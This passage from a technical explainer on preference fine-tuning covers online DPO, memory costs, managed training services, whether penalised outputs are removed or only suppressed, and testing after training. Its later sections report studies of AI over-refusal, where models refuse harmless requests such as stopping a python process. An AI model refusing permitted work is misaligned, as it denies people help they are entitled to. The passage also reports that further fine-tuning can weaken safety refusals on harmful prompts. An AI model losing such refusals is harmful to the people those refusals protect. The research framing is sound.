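The method picks the smallest $\beta$ at which another token beats the original answer by a margin that grows with the model's confidence in that answer, then trains the model towards the resulting probabilities. This relies on the model's probabilities already shifting in the right direction when its input contains "not", so it would not transfer directly to a factual mistake such as a wrong return period.

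### Online DPO and its cost

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a loop:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
4. The optimiser takes a step on the DPO loss.
5. The loop starts again with the updated model.

Unlike ordinary DPO, online DPO needs a reward model or another judge, but it does not need a critic. Like GRPO, it learns nothing from a prompt when a right-or-wrong check gives every answer the same result. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts.

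The extra computation goes into generating and scoring several answers to every prompt, then training on all the resulting pairs. Earlier data-selection methods reduced only the training computation, because they generated answers to every prompt before choosing the most useful pairs. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DOTA, which selects prompts before generating the answers.

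DOTA rates a pair by how large a gradient it would produce. A pair that the model has already learned produces a small gradient and changes the model little, however far apart the reward model's two scores are. Calculating gradients for every pair would take a lot of computation, and even the DPO weight needs a pass through both the policy and the reference model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that in online training the policy stays close to the reference, so the reference terms hardly matter and the ratio of the two answers' likelihoods under the current model is enough. Calculating that ratio takes one pass. On three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut the total computation to about a third and kept performance on 13 tasks at about the same level.

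### Data, memory and sampling

The table compares what each method needs. The memory figures are based on 8 billion parameters per model and a common training setup with Adam, which uses about 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one. They exclude the memory used to process and generate text.

| Method | Data | Models in memory | Samples during training | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
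| Weighted loss | Answers, each with a weight | Policy | No | 128 GB |
| DPO | Chosen and rejected pairs | Policy, reference | No | 144 GB |
| KTO | Answers marked good or bad | Policy, reference | No | 144 GB |
| Online DPO | Prompts and a reward model | Policy, reference, reward model | Yes | 160 GB |
| PPO | Prompts and a reward model | Policy, critic, reference, reward model | Yes | 288 GB |

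Most of PPO's extra memory is used by the critic, because the critic is trained too. A smaller critic would reduce the total, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model like the one Ivison and colleagues tried would take 140 GB by itself.

Some accounts, including *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, say that DPO keeps only the policy in memory. This is true if the developer computes the reference model's log probabilities in advance or uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it, so switching those matrices off restores the reference model. LoRA also reduces memory use for all of these methods because it trains so few parameters.

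PPO also takes more computing time, with four to eight times the training budget according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors for training and another 8 to generate answers.

Developers can combine these methods. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, its open model family from 2025, with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. This order makes sense because SFT prepares the reference model for DPO, and reinforcement learning, the most expensive stage, comes last, when the model already gives more right answers to reinforce. A developer with a few hundred complaints could reasonably stop after DPO and check whether the remaining mistakes justify reinforcement learning.

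### What developers can run today

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is no longer a practical choice for new projects. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped organisations that had never used the service from creating fine-tuning jobs. On July 2, it extended the restriction to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027.

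Existing OpenAI customers can still use DPO, and OpenAI lists three models for it, all from the GPT-4.1 family. Two of them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, will shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who fine-tuned one in early December 2026 would have about six weeks to use it.

Together AI offers DPO as a managed service. The developer uploads pairs of preferred and non-preferred answers, and the company runs the training. It recommends reducing a specific failure by pairing examples of it with the desired behaviour, and running SFT first if the data differ greatly from what the base model was trained on. The service reports the log probabilities of the preferred and non-preferred answers separately, so a developer can see whether the preferred answers are also becoming less likely. Its guide to preference tuning does not describe signed weights or a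 way to use a bad answer without a preferred one.

Three other services give developers more control over the loss, but none documents whether its built-in supervised loss accepts a weight of −1. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, takes a weight for every token, but its documented examples use only 0 for the prompt and 1 for the answer. Loops, a similar service from Baseten, multiplies the negative log probability at each position by the weight. A negative weight in that formula would reverse the training step, but Baseten describes only weights of zero and above. Fireworks AI describes weights of 0 and 1.

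All three services let developers write a custom loss from the log probabilities, which can include a minus sign, an unlikelihood penalty or NPO. Fireworks AI runs the model on its own machines and sends the log probabilities to the developer's computer, which calculates the loss and its gradients and sends the gradients back to update the model. This takes about 1.5 times the computation of a built-in loss and up to three times as long per step, which matters little for a few hundred complaints.

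Tinker and Loops also have built-in reinforcement learning losses, which take advantages instead of weights and so allow for negative numbers. The simplest of these losses, importance sampling, is

$$\ell_t = -A_t\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The companies intend the formula for fresh samples, but it would also work on a stored complaint if the developer first computed the starting model's log probabilities for that complaint and used them in the denominator. With an advantage of −1, the loss equals the ratio, which can't fall below zero. If the probability of "90" falls from 15% to 1.5%, the push on it drops to a tenth of its initial strength. The penalty is therefore bounded, much like TOPR's, and is applied token by token.

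Loops also has a built-in DPO loss, which Baseten still classes as a beta feature. The loss has a smoothing setting for pairs that may be mislabelled, which could help with preferences from a single rater. Not every model supports every loss. The long-context version of GLM 5.3, for example, supports neither DPO nor the ordinary supervised loss.

Developers with their own hardware can use TRL, Hugging Face's free library, which has trainers for SFT, DPO, KTO and online DPO. Its code is open, so developers can replace the supervised loss with a signed or bounded one. KTO is the easiest starting point for a file of marked answers because it doesn't need pairs or new code.

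A developer can easily test whether a service or library handles negative weights correctly by taking one training step on a single example with a weight of −1 and comparing the answer's log probability before and after. The log probability should fall. If it rises or stays the same, the software has probably ignored or changed the sign.

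## Whether a penalised behaviour is removed or only suppressed

Complaints cover particular answers to particular prompts. Suppose training stops the shop's chatbot from saying "You have 90 days" when a customer asks about returning a jacket. The chatbot may still say 90 days when someone asks in Spanish or requests a draft of the shop's returns page. In that case, training has suppressed the mistake in one setting without removing whatever produces it.

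*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of certain training data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which targets what appears in its outputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", judges removal by comparing the model with one retrained without the unwanted data. By that standard, a low probability for the penalised answer is weak evidence of removal. The model may still state the same fact in other words, and even a retrained model may give the answer some probability if the information appears elsewhere in its data.

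### Passwords the model learned by avoiding them

A penalty can even teach a model something new. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, demonstrated this with invented passwords and Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, so a model that had never seen it could do no better than a 1 in 26 chance per token. The training had three phases:

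1. Roger fine-tuned the model to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 specific ones after "regular". Each of the 2,560 appeared 60 times, always as the rejected answer. Roger froze the second half of the layers, so that the model would store the passwords early enough to use them in other contexts.
3. While DPO continued, Roger fine-tuned the model to write 95% of the rejected passwords after the word "reverse". The other 5%, 128 passwords, never appeared after that word.

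To avoid one random string among many, a model has to recognise it, so DPO made the model memorise the passwords. In the third phase, the 128 held-out passwords became more likely after "reverse", even though every training example that contained them had trained the model to make them less likely. At the peak, their tokens were on average 13% more likely than chance. The effect was consistent over eight runs and did not appear with new random passwords.

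The effect was also tiny. Raising each token's probability from 3.85% to 4.35% makes a whole password about seven times as likely, but its probability is still only about one in $6 \times 10^{21}$. The model therefore could not have recited a password. Roger found that the effect needed both the prefixes and the frozen layers. It appeared only in some models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the passwords were held out.

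The experiment is still a good reason to replace real passwords and personal details with placeholders before using an answer as a rejected example. Roger also warns that someone who can read the model's probabilities might spot a memorised secret because its tokens are abnormally unlikely.

### What DPO changes inside a model

Most bad answers are things the model could already write before anyone penalised them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at what happens to such an ability when DPO trains GPT-2 Medium to be less toxic. Each layer of the model has a block of neurons that adds the following to the hidden embedding $h$:

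$$\sum_i f(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

The vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ responds, and $v_i$ is what it adds. The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones close to zero.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the hidden embeddings and picked the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ best matched the toxic direction. DPO cut the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but it hardly changed these neurons. Earlier layers had shifted $h$ slightly, so the neurons activated less. For example, a neuron with $k = (2, -1)$ gets an input of 1.5 when $h = (1, 0.5)$ but −0.1 when $h = (0.3, 0.7)$, so it barely activates even though its weights are the same. A small edit to a few neurons, with no further training, brought the toxicity score back to 0.458.

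In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, found this explanation incomplete. In four pre-DPO models, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity those neurons had after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, which left a net reduction.

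DPO therefore does much more than bypass a few toxic neurons. The neurons' $v_i$ vectors barely changed in any of the four models. This fits suppression better than removal but doesn't prove it, because many small changes can add up to a large one. The return of toxicity in GPT-2 is stronger evidence of suppression, though it comes from one small, old model.

### Whether penalised content returns after further training

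Developers often fine-tune a model again for another purpose, and this harmless training may bring back unwanted content that a penalty only suppressed. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with NPO, the penalty that fades as the unwanted text becomes less likely relative to a reference model. NPO was used to penalise BBC news articles in one model and the Harry Potter books in another, and copies of each model were then fine-tuned on six unrelated tasks. In the table, "wording" measures how well the model reproduces the penalised text, and "facts" measures how well it answers questions about it.

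| Stage | News, wording | News, facts | Books, wording | Books, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 58.4 | 63.9 | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| After NPO | 2.5 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Then school maths | 35.4 | 52.7 | 9.7 | 38.0 |
| Then sorting news by topic | 14.0 | 53.9 | 1.4 | 36.4 |
| Then film-review sentiment | 3.6 | 44.1 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Then common-sense puzzles | 57.3 | 65.0 | 2.9 | 38.0 |
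| Then logical inference | 32.5 | 48.6 | 8.6 | 33.4 |
| Then paraphrase detection | 33.5 | 54.2 | 9.6 | 31.6 |

The common-sense puzzles restored almost all of the news wording, while the film reviews restored hardly any. Most of the books' wording did not return, but more than half of the factual score did in every case. Some of this may be recovery from general damage, because NPO had also cut the news model's score on articles it was meant to remember, from 55.2 to 36.3, and the puzzles raised it to 54.4. But the puzzles didn't contain the penalised articles, so the model must have kept the information.

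Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term that makes the model less sensitive to later training. The score for news wording then stayed at 2.1 or below after all six tasks, but the score for book facts still rose from 0 to between 14 and 31. On another model, the added term increased training time from 15 to 118 minutes.

Recovery also varied in other studies. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), a model was penalised on news articles and then given ordinary chat training. Its score for facts rose from 40.2 to 58.1, but its score for exact wording rose only from 12.3 to 14.3. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that after harmless training on Wikipedia text, models stayed well below their original accuracy on penalised topics.

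Similar phrasing may explain some of the variation. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on harmless questions. In one comparison, 23 steps on similarly phrased questions about different authors brought back 80% of the forgotten authors' full names, while 23 steps on other questions about the forgotten authors brought back none.

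The penalty had fallen mainly on the answers' stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and much less on the names, just as a penalty on "You have 90 days" also falls on "You have". When the researchers supplied the stock opening, the model still completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Rewording the questions in many ways before applying the penalty largely prevented the names from returning, and the model remembered more about the other authors. A developer can do the same with a complaint by pairing the bad answer with several versions of the customer's question.

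Yoon and colleagues also compared NPO with a version of DPO that trained the model to decline the question. DPO suppressed the names sooner, but they returned almost completely within a few steps of further training, while NPO's suppression was more durable.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation. A penalty may reduce the total probability of unwanted answers without changing their probabilities relative to each other. For example, if the probabilities of the unwanted answers "90" and "60" fall from 30% and 10% to 0.9% and 0.3%, "90" is still three times as likely as "60", and later training can scale both up again. The theory covers content the model learned in fine-tuning, but not content it learned in pretraining.

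Further training can also weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that DPO on ordinary Chatbot Arena preferences lowered models' refusal rates on harmful prompts by about 9 percentage points on average.

### When the penalty spreads too far

A penalty can also affect answers that were fine. If the shop's warranty really lasts 90 days, a chatbot trained away from "90" may start getting that wrong. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), NPO cut the models' similarity to penalised books from near 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.3 on measures of style and content. Similarity to books the models were supposed to keep also fell, to about 0.8.

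Researchers have most often measured this kind of spread as over-refusal, where safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. Both models then refused over 90% of harmful requests, but also over 20% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

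The researchers trace this to shared gradients. Training a model to refuse one prompt raises its probability of refusing another roughly in proportion to how much the two prompts' gradients overlap. The overlap between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them was high throughout training. To address this, the researchers add a stage before safety training that teaches the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently.

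That experiment used SFT. With DPO, over-refusal has moved in both directions:

- In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered fell from 91.8% to 80.7% after DPO. With some ways of choosing the pairs, safety reached 100% while the over-refusal score fell as low as 51.8%.
- In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained with SFT to refuse harmful requests in Hausa also refused 40.5% of harmless ones. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt.

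DPO can also weaken the refusals it is meant to strengthen, as it did with Llama-3-8B-Instruct when most preference pairs contrasted two refusals. DPO's effect also depends on the model. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct became the safest model tested and the most prone to over-refusal, while Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's refusal rate stayed stable even with the largest training sets.

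The most direct remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes DPO pairs in which a helpful answer is chosen and a needless refusal is rejected. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that harmless examples sharing wording with the harmful ones worked better than a general dataset, even when there were far fewer of them. For the shop, that would mean adding questions to which "90 days" is the right answer. The wording of the refusals also matters, since in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) models trained only on the reasons for refusing rejected fewer harmless requests than models trained on explicit refusal statements.

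### What to test after training

The training metrics can look nearly perfect when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a DPO run in which the model preferred the chosen answer in nearly every training pair, but refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it wrote its own answers. The metric compares two given answers, but the output users see depends on the tokens the model picks, starting with the first.

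A developer should therefore have the model write new answers, and compare them with answers to the same prompts from before training. For the return-period mistake, useful tests include:

- new wordings, such as "Can I still bring back a coat I bought in May?", along with misspellings and other languages the customers use
- other contexts, such as the middle of a long conversation, a request for a returns page, or an answer that already begins "You have"
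- related abilities, such as giving the warranty period, working out a return date, and answering harmless questions that resemble the penalised ones
- general quality, including a standard benchmark or two and a sample of ordinary conversations that someone actually reads.

One answer per prompt without the mistake is weak evidence that the model has stopped making it. If the model still makes the mistake 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, and a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance. The developer should also repeat the tests after any later fine-tuning, even if that fine-tuning is unrelated to returns.

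Counting refusals by their opening words is unreliable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this method with AI judges that read the whole reply. The method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the method gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. The study also shows why developers should test a model separately from any filter around it. On a set of difficult but harmless prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

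### When suppression is enough

For many complaints, suppression is a better goal than removal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, calls suppression a pragmatic alternative because true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, may make the model less useful and is hard to guarantee. A shop, for example, only needs its chatbot to avoid rudeness or bullet points with customers, even if the model is still capable of them. If the shop controls all later training, it can check whether the behaviour has come back.

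Suppression is much less adequate for private data or dangerous knowledge, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights, because other people can then retrain the model. Private data is best left out of the training set.

Some faults, such as overused phrases, only need suppressing. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" in its stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. The paper's first remedy involves no training. A program checks the text as the model writes it. Whenever a listed phrase appears, the program goes back to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. At a moderate setting, it discourages "tapestry" but still allows it in an essay about tapestries, which would be impossible if the model had lost the word. However, the program made generation 69% to 96% slower.

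The second remedy trains the model to avoid overused phrases. It trains only at the token where such a phrase begins, makes several alternatives more likely until they lead that token by a set margin, and penalises changes to the logits of all other tokens. This avoids penalising the harmless words in the rest of the answer and limits the squeezing effect. It cut the listed phrases by 83% to 92% and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO on the same pairs cut them by 80% to 82%, but writing quality fell by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale.
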